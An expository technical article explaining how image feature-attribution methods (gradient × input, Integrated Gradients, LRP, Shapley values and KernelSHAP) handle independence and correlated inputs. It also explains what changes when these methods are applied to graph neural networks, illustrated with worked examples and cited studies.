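# Why image attribution methods treat inputs as independent, and what breaks on graph-structured data

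## Attribution scores and graph neural networks

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. They give each input an attribution score, a number representing how much that input contributed to the prediction. In an image classifier the inputs are pixels, and colouring each pixel by its score produces a heatmap. The best-known methods appeared between 2015 and 2017, and their authors explained and tested them largely on images.

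A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input, which is a set of nodes and the edges between them. The nodes may be atoms and the edges chemical bonds, or the nodes scientific papers and the edges citations. Researchers have applied image attribution methods to GNNs with few changes, since most of the formulas need only a differentiable function with a numerical output, and a GNN is one. It is less clear whether the resulting scores mean the same thing on a graph as on an image, and the answer depends on the details of both the methods and the networks.

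### What a heatmap states

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, considered a classifier whose output f(x) is positive when an object is present in the image x and negative when it is absent. They wanted to give each pixel a score so that the scores add up, at least approximately, to f(x). A positive score marks evidence for the object and a negative score marks evidence against it. A heatmap of these scores shows how each pixel contributes to the classifier's output, but it is an unreliable guide to where the object is, because the evidence can lie outside the object. In their heatmaps of handwritten digits, for example, the blank area at the top of the image strongly supports "4", because a stroke there would close the loop and make a 9.

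Measuring a contribution also requires a point of comparison. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. The paper models this absence with a baseline, a reference input x′ for which the network's prediction is neutral. It uses an all-black picture as the baseline for images and an all-zeros vector for text.

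With a baseline in place, it is possible to demand that the accounts balance. Completeness is the property that the scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

sum of all scores = f(x) − f(x′)

If a classifier outputs 0.9 for a photograph and 0 for the black image, the pixel scores must total 0.9. Other names for this property include "summation to delta", "local accuracy" and, in game theory, "efficiency". It is a weak requirement on its own, since a method that assigned the whole 0.9 to one corner pixel would satisfy it. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves the total but gives every input a score of the same sign, which is not a realistic account of the evidence in many classification problems.

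### Four ways to compute the scores

**Gradient × input** multiplies the slope of the output with respect to an input by that input's value:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a linear model that predicts future capital from two investments as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, are how much the predicted capital would rise with one more unit of each investment. Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives that investment's contribution to the total. If an investor puts nothing into the second investment, its contribution is zero, even though it has the better return.

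For a linear function with no constant term, the products sum to the output, but for a nonlinear function they may not. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the score is also zero, even though x is the only input and the output has risen from 0 to 1.

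**Integrated Gradients** (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in response, averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies it by the change in the input:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In effect, the method moves all the inputs together from the baseline in tiny steps and credits each input with the part of each output change that its own movement causes. In the example just given, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1. Completeness holds here for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, approximating the integral takes between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network.

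**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced two years before IG, works backwards through the layers. It starts with the output value as the "relevance" of the output neuron. Each neuron j then divides its relevance Rⱼ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one fed in:

share of neuron i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j, and zⱼ is the total that arrives at j, including j's constant bias term. The relevance of a neuron is the sum of the shares it receives, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels. Every layer has the same total relevance, except for what the bias terms absorb or add and a little lost to a small constant that keeps the division stable. This form of LRP has no explicit baseline, and its target is f(x) itself. Ancona and colleagues prove that in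 networks whose only non-linearity is ReLU, this version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input, so agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than their separate derivations suggest.

**The Shapley value** comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are present, and let n be the number of inputs. The score of input i is

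φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over all sets S that leave i out. The formula looks forbidding, but the factorials only count orderings. Let the inputs join one at a time, record how much the output changes when i joins, and average over all the orders in which they could have joined.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought the Shapley value into general use under the name SHAP. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LRP, all explain a prediction as a sum of one term per input, and that within this class only the Shapley value combines completeness with two further properties. First, an absent input gets no credit. Second, if a model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same whatever other inputs are present, its score must not fall, a property called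 consistency. The theorem does not define "absent". Lundberg and Lee take v(S) to be the model's expected output given the values of the inputs in S, and they offer an approximation that treats the inputs as statistically independent. Exact evaluation over every subset is infeasible for images, since even one of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs.

IG and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness but can still give different attributions. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" compares them on the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight path from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so IG gives it all the credit. In the Shapley calculation, whichever input is added second produces the entire change, so each gets ½. The output is an interaction, a quantity that exists only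 when both inputs are present, and the function doesn't determine how to split it. The paper calls a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

This kind of disagreement is also common outside textbook functions. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It concludes that every method makes assumptions and that a heatmap is meaningful only relative to the baseline, path or removal rule used to produce it.

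### Deletion tests

Because the methods disagree, researchers check them against the network, usually with a deletion test. They remove the inputs with the highest scores, run the network again, and measure how much the output changes. The size of that change is the deletion fidelity of the scores.

Bach and colleagues ran an early version of this test on handwritten digits, with white pixels coded as −1 and black ones as 1, so they could flip a pixel by multiplying it by −1. Over 1,011 threes and 983 fours, the prediction for the correct digit dropped sharply when they flipped the highest-scored pixels first, but only slowly when they began with pixels whose scores were near zero. The heatmaps had therefore identified which pixels mattered for the prediction.

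Sundararajan and colleagues identified a weakness in the test early on. An image with scattered pixels altered may look like nothing in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. They found no empirical test that could distinguish between a bad attribution method, a badly behaved model and an artefact of the alteration, so they turned to axioms. The amount removed at once also matters. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the resulting map picked out the main subject only if the squares were large.

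A single pixel carries little of a picture's content, as Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) point out in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, but replacing one atom can turn a molecule into a different substance or an impossible one.

### How a graph neural network computes

A GNN usually receives two tables, the node features X and the adjacency matrix A. X has one row of numbers per node. The matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge connects the row's node to the column's node and a 0 elsewhere. In Cora, a standard citation-network benchmark, X has 2,708 rows, one per paper, and 1,433 columns recording the words in each paper, while A records 5,429 citation links. The task is to sort the papers into seven subjects.

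The network then updates every node's representation from those of its neighbours, layer by layer. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme, which they named message passing. In each layer a node v sums the messages from its neighbours and combines the sum with its own state:

mᵥ = Σ M(hᵥ, hᵤ, eᵤᵥ), summed over the neighbours u of v

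new hᵥ = U(hᵥ, mᵥ)

The vector hᵥ is the node's current representation, which starts as its row of X, and eᵤᵥ holds any features of the edge. M and U are learned functions. A readout function combines the final representations of all the nodes to predict a property of the whole graph, such as the energy of a molecule. To classify a single node, the network uses that node's final representation. After one layer, a node's representation depends on its direct neighbours, and after k layers, it depends on everything within k steps.

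Three versions of the update recur in work on attribution, and they differ in how much weight a neighbour gets.

*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN). A GCN first adds a self-loop to every node, an edge from the node to itself, so that the node keeps its own information. It then normalises by degree. If dᵥ is the number of edges at v, including the self-loop, the message from u to v has weight 1/√(dᵤdᵥ). This keeps well-connected nodes from dominating, but it also makes each weight depend on the number of edges at both nodes, so adding an edge at v changes the weights of v's existing edges.

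The graph isomorphism network (GIN) takes a plain sum instead. Xu, Hu and colleagues designed it in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) after studying which graphs a GNN can tell apart. The average is 1 whether a node has one neighbour with the value 1 or two such neighbours, while the sum is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. GIN multiplies the node's own representation by 1 + ε, where ε is a fixed or learned number, adds the representations of the neighbours, and feeds the total through a small neural network.

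The graph attention network (GAT) computes its weights from the features. In the design of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, a small learned function takes the representations of v and u and returns a number eᵥᵤ, and a softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to 1 over the neighbourhood:

αᵥᵤ = exp(eᵥᵤ) / Σ exp(eᵥₖ), summed over v and its neighbours k

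A change in one neighbour's features can thus alter both its own message and the weight on everyone else's.

A graph with three nodes in a line, 1–2–3, illustrates the difference. Each node has a self-loop and a single feature, with the values 4, 1 and 0, and all the learned transformations of the features equal 1. The middle node collects the following in the first layer.

| Network | Weight on a neighbour's value | Total at node 2 |
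|---|---|---|
| GIN, with ε = 0 | 1 | 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 |
| GCN | 1/√(dᵤdᵥ) | 4/√6 + 1/3 + 0/√6 ≈ 1.97 |
| GAT | αᵥᵤ, from the features | somewhere between 0 and 4 |

### Where the graph enters

Baldassarre and Azizpour describe an image as a graph, with pixels as nodes and edges between adjacent pixels. Images are a special case because the grid is regular and all the information is on the nodes. A convolutional network combines each pixel with its neighbors, which are in the same relative positions in every image. The grid is part of the architecture and doesn't vary between inputs, so there is no reason to score it in a heatmap.

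A graph's connections are part of the input data. Two molecules can contain the same atoms with different bonds, and the network must respond to the difference. Kipf and Welling therefore write their model as f(X, A), where X contains the node features and A is the adjacency matrix. X enters the computation once, at the first layer, while A is used in every layer because each round of messages follows the edges. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) write in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* that the input graph defines "the connectivity of the network itself". GAT is the clearest example. Its attention function could compare any node with any other, and the graph acts only as a mask that restricts the comparison to neighbours. Without the mask, the layer would have no structural information.

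An attribution method that scores the first layer, as the image methods do, scores the node features X but not the adjacency matrix A. Baldassarre and Azizpour observe that when edges have no features, neither gradients nor relevance reach them, even though the presence of an edge is information.

### The three-node line, worked through

The line graph 1–2–3 is small enough to work through a whole GNN by hand. Its nodes have features x₁, x₂ and x₃. The edge between nodes 1 and 2 has weight a, and the edge between nodes 2 and 3 has weight b. A weight of 1 means that the edge is present and 0 that it is absent, though the formulas accept any value in between. The self-loops always have weight 1. Each of the network's two layers replaces every node's value with the weighted sum of its own value and its neighbours' values. The network has no ReLU, bias or degree normalisation, and every learned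 weight is 1. This is GIN with ε = 0 and its small neural network removed. The output is node 3's value after the second layer.

After the first layer the nodes hold:

- node 1: x₁ + a·x₂
- node 2: a·x₁ + x₂ + b·x₃
- node 3: b·x₂ + x₃

In the second layer node 3 adds b times the value at node 2 to its own:

f = b·(a·x₁ + x₂ + b·x₃) + (b·x₂ + x₃)

f = ab·x₁ + 2b·x₂ + (b² + 1)·x₃

With both edges present and the features (4, 1, 0), the first layer gives 5, 5 and 1, and the output is 5 + 1 = 6.

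Each coefficient sums the contributions of the two-step routes from a node to node 3. Node 1 has one route, across both edges, which gives ab. Node 2 has two routes, one using its self-loop and then the edge to node 3, the other using the edge first and then node 3's self-loop, which together give 2b. Node 3 also has two routes. Using its self-loop twice gives the 1, and going to node 2 and back gives b².

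This function is linear in the features, which is about the easiest case for an attribution method, but it is nonlinear in the edges. The first feature is multiplied by ab, so it reaches the output only when both edges are present, and b appears squared because both layers use that edge.

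## Three meanings of independent inputs

The claim that image attribution methods treat pixels as independent can mean three things. The first is that the method gives each pixel its own score, so any joint effect of two pixels has to be divided between them. The second is that the method changes a pixel while leaving its neighbours unchanged. The third is that the method treats pixels as statistically independent, so that the value of one pixel gives no information about the value of the next.

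Every method in the previous section gives one score per input, and nearly all rely on changing inputs separately. Statistical independence matters only for KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's procedure for estimating Shapley values. Whether KernelSHAP needs it depends on what its scores should estimate.

### One score per input

Sarpong and Commey write the shared form of these explanations as

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

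where zᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is its score, and φ₀ is the output at the baseline. Completeness makes g agree with the model when every input is present, but g can be wrong for every combination in between.

Their example is the product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), both IG and the Shapley value attribute ½ to each input. When only x₁ is present, the formula for g therefore gives ½, but the model outputs 0. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, IG attributes 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, even though the model and prediction are the same.

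A method that gives each input one score has no separate scores for interactions between inputs, so it must use some rule to divide their effects among the inputs. This loses information about a non-additive model whether or not its inputs are correlated, but the method does not assume that the model is additive.

### Changing one input at a time

Occlusion, the simplest deletion method, sets an input to zero and records the drop in output, f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0). Ancona and colleagues show that this equals xᵢ times the average slope of the output as xᵢ alone moves from zero to its actual value. Gradient × input multiplies xᵢ by the slope at the actual input, and IG multiplies it by the average slope as all the inputs move together from zero. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), occlusion and gradient × input both give each input a score of 1, which adds up to twice the output, while IG gives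 each input ½.

IG moves all the inputs along its path, but at each point it still takes partial derivatives, which measure the effect of a tiny change in one input with the others held fixed. LRP divides up the activations of a single run without varying any inputs. In ReLU networks, however, its basic rule matches gradient × input, so its scores there also reflect the effects of changing one input at a time.

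This requires only that the network accept the altered inputs, and an image classifier accepts any array of pixel values. It still produces an output for an unnatural array, but that output may be uninformative because training did not constrain it.

The completeness of IG needs no statistical assumption either. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

df/dt = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

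Integrating both sides from t = 0 to t = 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right. This derivation uses no probability distribution, so completeness holds even if every pixel is an exact copy of its neighbour.

Correlation can still make the scores less useful, because a path may pass through inputs unlike any real ones. This problem is fairly mild for images with a black baseline, because the path consists of dimmer versions of the same photograph, which keep the brightness ratios between neighbouring pixels.

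### How KernelSHAP fills in missing inputs

A network cannot run on half an input, so for the Shapley value Lundberg and Lee take v(S) to be the expected output given the values that are present:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Computing this requires the distribution of the missing inputs given the values of the present ones. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, identify the step where KernelSHAP assumes independence. It replaces this conditional distribution, p(missing | present), with the overall distribution of the missing inputs, p(missing). To do so, it keeps the present values, copies the missing ones from a randomly chosen training example, runs the model on the combination, and averages the outputs over many such examples. The rest of KernelSHAP, a weighted regression over patterns of present and missing inputs, does not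 assume independence.

| Method | How it varies the inputs | Needs statistically independent inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Each one alone, by a tiny amount, at the actual input | No |
| IG | Each one alone, by a tiny amount, at every point on the path | No |
| LRP | Not at all; it divides up the activations of one run | No |
| Occlusion | One input or patch at a time, set to zero | No |
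| KernelSHAP | Groups of inputs, replaced with values from other examples | Yes, if v(S) is the conditional expectation |

The condition in the last row matters because the average that KernelSHAP computes is well defined for any data, correlated or not. Independence is necessary only for that average to equal the conditional expectation, so anyone who wants the average itself is making no false assumption.

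### A copied feature

A two-input model shows how much the two versions of v(S) can differ. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the model ignores x₂, and let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁ in all the data. Suppose both features average 0 and the input to explain is (1, 1).

| Inputs present | v(S), missing values filled in independently | v(S), conditioned on what is present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
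| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of x₁** | **1** | **½** |
| **Shapley value of x₂** | **0** | **½** |

The columns differ only where x₂ alone is present. Independent filling draws x₁ from the whole dataset, where it averages 0. Conditioning sets x₁ to 1, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. Under conditioning, either feature alone therefore produces the whole output, so the first one added gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½. Both pairs of scores satisfy completeness.

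Replacing the model with f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ changes no predictions on real data. Independent filling now gives all the credit to x₂, while conditioning still gives ½ to each. Gradient × input and IG with a zero baseline give the same attributions as independent filling in both cases, though neither uses a data distribution.

The same thing happens in the three-node line 1–2–3. With both edges present, the network's output is x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, which is 6 for the features (4, 1, 0). Suppose the features average zero over the dataset, x₂ is always a quarter of x₁, and x₃ is unrelated to both. Independent filling attributes 4, 2 and 0 to the nodes, as does IG with a zero baseline. Conditioning, with the same network and edges, attributes 3, 3 and 0, because x₁ and x₂ each determine the other.

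### Shapley values for dependent features

Aas and colleagues take conditioning as the goal and try to estimate the conditional distribution that KernelSHAP skips. They propose four ways to do it:

- Fit a multivariate normal distribution to the features, for which the conditional distribution has an exact formula.
- Keep each feature's observed distribution and model only the dependence between features as normal (a Gaussian copula).
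- Draw the missing values from training examples, giving more weight to those whose present values resemble the input's.
- Use the weighted examples when few features are present, and one of the two normal models otherwise, since similar examples become scarce as the number of features to match grows.

They tested these on simulated data with 3 and 10 features, where they could compute the conditional Shapley values numerically and measure the average error. In a linear model with three normally distributed features, KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but every repaired version beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test, with 10 skewed features and a tree-based model, the average error was 1.18 for KernelSHAP and 0.20 for the best combined method. TreeSHAP, a variant for tree models that is supposed to account for some of the dependence, also had an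 error of 1.18. Among the repairs, the normal model was best for normal data, and the weighted examples were best when the data fell into two clusters.

They also explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. KernelSHAP and the new method gave similar scores to two features that were nearly independent of the rest, but very different scores to two strongly dependent ones. Adding up the scores within groups of related features did not remove the disagreement. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the new method lowered it most under KernelSHAP. The correct scores for these customers are unknown, so the example shows how much the choice of method matters but not which method is right.

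In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object to the spliced inputs themselves. Combining half of one example with half of another usually produces a point outside the data manifold, the region of input space where real data lie. The model has not been trained on such points and may behave erratically there.

One of their tests used 10,000 generated points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden bit. In the remaining 1%, the first five features read the opposite bit. A tree-based outlier detector found these points with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation should give the five altered features the largest scores. With independent filling, a quarter of the explanations failed at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditioning failed far less often. The detector's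 outputs showed that independent filling was creating new outliers, because splicing a point whose bit is 0 with a point whose bit is 1 breaks the usual pattern.

Another test exploited the fact that training does little to constrain a model's output on inputs unlike the data. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on any change in its output when only the person's sex changed. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the people, presumably by inferring sex from other features. The two networks had similar scores for sex under conditioning. But under independent filling, which KernelSHAP uses, the new network's score dropped to zero, so an auditor relying on KernelSHAP would have thought its predictions no longer depended on sex.

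They propose two fixes that work on larger inputs than the methods of Aas and colleagues do. One trains a generative model to fill in the missing values plausibly. The other trains a surrogate network to predict the original model's output from a partial input, which estimates v(S) directly. They score each fix by the squared difference between its estimate from the partial input and the original model's output on the full input. This error cannot reach zero, since a partial input leaves the output uncertain.

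| Data | Independent filling | Generative model | Surrogate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, 10 yes/no features | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

For the drug data they could also calculate the best achievable error, 0.0436, and the surrogate nearly reached it. The surrogate needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative method, but each model to be explained needs its own surrogate.

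These error figures share a limitation with the simulations of Aas and colleagues. In both, the conditional expectation is the right answer by definition, so independent filling was bound to do worse when features were dependent. The results show that the repairs estimate the conditional expectation well, but not whether it is the right quantity to estimate. The outlier and census experiments are better evidence against independent filling, because the failures there don't depend on that definition in the same way.

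### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued since about 2019 over whether to fill in removed inputs independently of the remaining ones or condition on them, and the terminology makes the argument hard to follow. "Marginal", "interventional" and "off-manifold" usually refer to independent filling, while "conditional", "observational" and "on-manifold" usually refer to conditioning.

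The main argument for independent filling is that a feature the model ignores should get no credit. Conditioning violates this requirement, as the copied feature shows. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) attributes a causal version of the argument to earlier work by Janzing and colleagues. Setting the model's second input to 1 does not change the first, even though observing that x₂ = 1 tells us something about x₁. If v(S) should measure the effect of setting the inputs in S, the remaining inputs keep their overall distribution, and independent filling is exactly correct.

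The argument for conditioning is that an explanation should depend only on how a model behaves on inputs that can occur. Two models that agree on all real data should then get the same explanation, and only conditioning guarantees this.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the application, and they give an example for each side. In the first, a logistic regression predicts whether loan applicants will default, and an applicant wants to know what to change. They set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk dropped much faster when the ranking came from independent filling. That result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's independent-filling score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the change the test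 produces.

In the second example, the aim is to find genes that influence the response to a cancer drug. The data were real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, with a simulated response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to put weight on one gene in a correlated group and none on the others, so a gene with no weight may still be a true cause. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40. However, Chen and colleagues found that credit also spreads across correlated genes if the lasso is replaced with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. This requires no change in how missing values are filled in. If the problem is that the model's weights are arbitrary among correlated genes, it seems more natural to fix the model than to make the explanation compensate for it.

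Crediting unused features can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, but that feature still received a substantial score under conditioning because it correlates with features the model uses. The same effect could reveal that a model relies on proxies for a sensitive attribute.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) uses the model f = x₁ with dependent features to show why both sides sound reasonable. If x₁ is a defendant's record of reoffending and x₂ is race, the defendant should see that race has no direct effect on the score. If x₁ is a patient's high heart rate, x₂ is obesity and the output is heart attack risk, the patient should hear about obesity, since losing weight may lower the heart rate. The paper splits each conditional score into a direct part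 and a part that comes through other features. In the copied-feature example, the ½ for x₁ is entirely direct and the ½ for x₂ is entirely due to dependence. The split makes the unused feature easy to spot, though the direct parts no longer sum to the change in output. Michiels and colleagues consider conditional scores true to both the data and the model, so they partly disagree with Chen and colleagues.

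The hospital example relies on knowledge of what causes what, which conditioning cannot supply. Losing weight helps only if obesity raises the heart rate, not if a third factor causes both. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) compares these cases for linear models. Ordinary conditional scores are the same whether one feature causes the other or both have a common cause. Causal scores, which use causal knowledge, match the scores from independent filling in the common-cause case. Patients who want advice need causal scores, but as Michiels and colleagues acknowledge, the necessary knowledge is often unavailable.

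Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fills in missing values as an intervention would, then discards combinations that fall outside a chosen region Z of realistic inputs:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z ]

The "do" means that the values in S are set by hand. A classifier trained to recognise realistic inputs can stand in for Z. Restricting inputs to Z prevents tricks like the one in the census experiment, because the model's behaviour outside Z no longer affects the scores. It also avoids training a surrogate network, which Taufiq and colleagues consider harder than training the original model. With very strong dependence, though, this compromise gives nearly the same scores as conditioning. If x₂ is a copy of x₁ and Z is a narrow band around the line x₁ = x₂, setting x₂ to 1 leaves only combinations in which x₁ is also near 1, so the scores are about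 ½ each.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy, but much of the disagreement goes away once the question is specific. Someone who wants to know what a trained network computed has good reason to prefer independent filling, and Chen and colleagues believe most uses of attribution have this aim. However, the network behaves unreliably on spliced inputs, which is a practical problem even for those who reject conditioning in principle.

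### Correlated pixels

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the independence assumption is false for photographs, just as it is for bank records. When Frye and colleagues spliced handwritten digits pixel by pixel, the results did not look like digits. Filling in missing pixels independently spread faint scores over the whole area of the digit, while the scores followed the strokes when the filling was conditioned on the remaining pixels.

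Even so, the damage is easy to overlook in a heatmap because people read heatmaps by region. If credit moves from one pixel to a similar one beside it, the picture hardly changes. In a table of bank data, the same shift moves credit from one named feature to another, which changes the explanation.

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*. They generated artificial maps of sea-surface temperature with 460 ocean cells, using correlations from real observations, and strengthened the correlations in steps to make nine versions of the data. The quantity to predict was a sum of 460 functions, one per cell, so each cell's true contribution was known. They trained 360 fully connected networks, ten for each combination of correlation level and training-set size, and compared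 the networks' attribution maps with the true contributions.

Stronger correlation made agreement with the true contributions much more variable, without lowering the average. With limited training data, some maps matched the true contributions closely and others matched them poorly. With a million training examples, the match was close at every correlation level. Gradient × input and KernelSHAP showed the same pattern. Deletion-type tests of how well the scores described each network did not get worse as correlation rose, so Krell and colleagues conclude that the networks themselves differed. When neighbouring cells carry nearly the same information, a network can learn to rely on any of them.

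Merging the cells into 2 × 2 blocks raised the agreement substantially, which suggests that much of the disagreement was between close neighbours. Running KernelSHAP on whole blocks gave the same result as adding up the scores of single cells afterwards. This would be expected if the scores were accurate and the networks had merely chosen different cells within a block.

This is compatible with the finding of Aas and colleagues that KernelSHAP goes wrong at correlations as low as 0.05. The two studies use different standards of truth, so a method can pass one test and fail the other on the same data. Krell and colleagues count a cell's own function as its contribution, the answer that is true to the model, while Aas and colleagues count the conditional Shapley value.

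Krell and colleagues' design also favours the attribution methods. A sum of separate functions has no interactions to divide among the inputs, and spliced inputs do little to distort the output of a network that has learned such a sum. They note that the results might differ for other functions and for convolutional networks. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, an earlier study of a convolutional network that forecasts coastal fog, found that the explanations changed greatly depending on how the researchers grouped the grid cells, and warned against relying on a single grouping.

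Blocks of pixels are easy to define because every image uses the same grid and adjacent cells usually show the same thing. Graphs have no standard blocks. Neighbouring atoms in a molecule may be different elements with different roles, so moving credit from one to the other can change the chemical explanation.

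## What a node's score measures when nodes exchange messages

An image attribution method run on a GNN uses node features in place of pixel values and produces a heatmap over nodes. Two papers from 2019 adapted several popular methods this way. The heatmaps often look sensible, but a node's score can be much smaller than its importance to the prediction.

### The first node heatmaps

*Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) adapts three image attribution methods to graphs of any shape. The simplest, the saliency map, takes the gradient of a class score with respect to a node's features, discards the negative entries, and uses the length of the remaining vector as the node's score.

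Class activation mapping (CAM) starts from the other end of the network. It applies to networks that average the final representations of all the nodes and then compute each class score as a weighted sum of the averaged features. The score of node n is

score of node n = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ · Fₖₙ )

where Fₖₙ is feature k of node n after the last layer and wₖ is that feature's weight for the class. Grad-CAM replaces the learned weights with averaged gradients, so it also works for other architectures. The third method, excitation backpropagation, resembles LRP, but it passes a probability back through the layers and divides it only among inputs with positive weights.

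CAM scores nodes after they have exchanged messages. The networks in this study had three layers, so a node's score reflected information from everything within three steps of it. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) warns that final representations may not reflect the importance of the inputs.

On the three-node line 1–2–3, CAM and gradient × input can disagree about which node matters most. Suppose the readout adds up the final values of all three nodes, instead of using only node 3's. With features 4, 1 and 0, the final values are 10, 11 and 6, and these are also the CAM scores. Gradient × input gives 20, 7 and 0. Both sets of scores add up to the output, 27. CAM ranks node 2 first because it collects messages from both sides, while gradient × input ranks node 1 first because most of the signal started there. In an image, the information at a location comes from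 the patch around it, so CAM at least assigns credit near the source. In a small molecule, three steps along the bonds can cover much of the molecule, so the source may be far from the atom that gets the credit.

Pope and colleagues tested the methods on three sets of molecules and on graphs of the objects in photographs, which the network had to classify as country or urban and as indoor or outdoor. They measured fidelity as the drop in accuracy after occluding every node that scored above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Saliency maps had the highest or joint-highest fidelity on all five tasks. Pope and colleagues still recommended Grad-CAM, because the saliency maps for the two classes were nearly identical.

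Part of the difference in fidelity between the saliency maps and Grad-CAM probably reflects how much each method removed. On the molecules, the saliency maps marked over 99% of the atoms, so occluding the marked atoms erased nearly everything. Grad-CAM's maps for the two classes hardly overlapped, so each covered only about half of the atoms on average.

### The infection experiment

Baldassarre and Azizpour used a task with a known causal rule. Each node is a person who is either sick or healthy and may be immune. Each directed edge is a relationship, which may be virtual. A sick person infects everyone they have a non-virtual edge to, except people who are immune. They trained a network with a single message-passing layer on 100,000 random graphs to predict who is sick after one step.

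They compared LRP with two gradient methods. Sensitivity analysis scores an input by the squared gradient, but they kept the gradient's sign for the detailed plots. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, so it keeps only influences that raise the output.

| Method | A healthy person whom a neighbour infects | An immune person with a sick neighbour |
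|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Mainly the person's own health | The person's immunity, with a negative gradient |
| Guided backpropagation | The sick neighbour, with very little on the edge | The sick neighbour |
| LRP | The sick neighbour and the non-virtual edge (positive), the person's initial health (negative) | Mainly the person, with weak opposing contributions from neighbours |

Sensitivity analysis highlights the infected person because the predicted infection would be stronger if that person had been sicker at the start. This is true of the network, but it doesn't explain where the infection came from. Guided backpropagation fails on the immune person because immunity lowers the output, so its gradient is negative and the method discards it. That leaves only the sick neighbour, which is evidence against the prediction. Baldassarre and Azizpour found LRP's explanations the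 most natural, since it divides up the output itself and can show evidence for and against the prediction.

LRP also benefited from the coding of the yes/no features, which used −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. The basic LRP rule multiplies each weight by the value that passes through it, so a feature coded 0 cannot receive relevance. If "healthy" had been coded 0, LRP could not have counted a person's initial health as evidence against infection.

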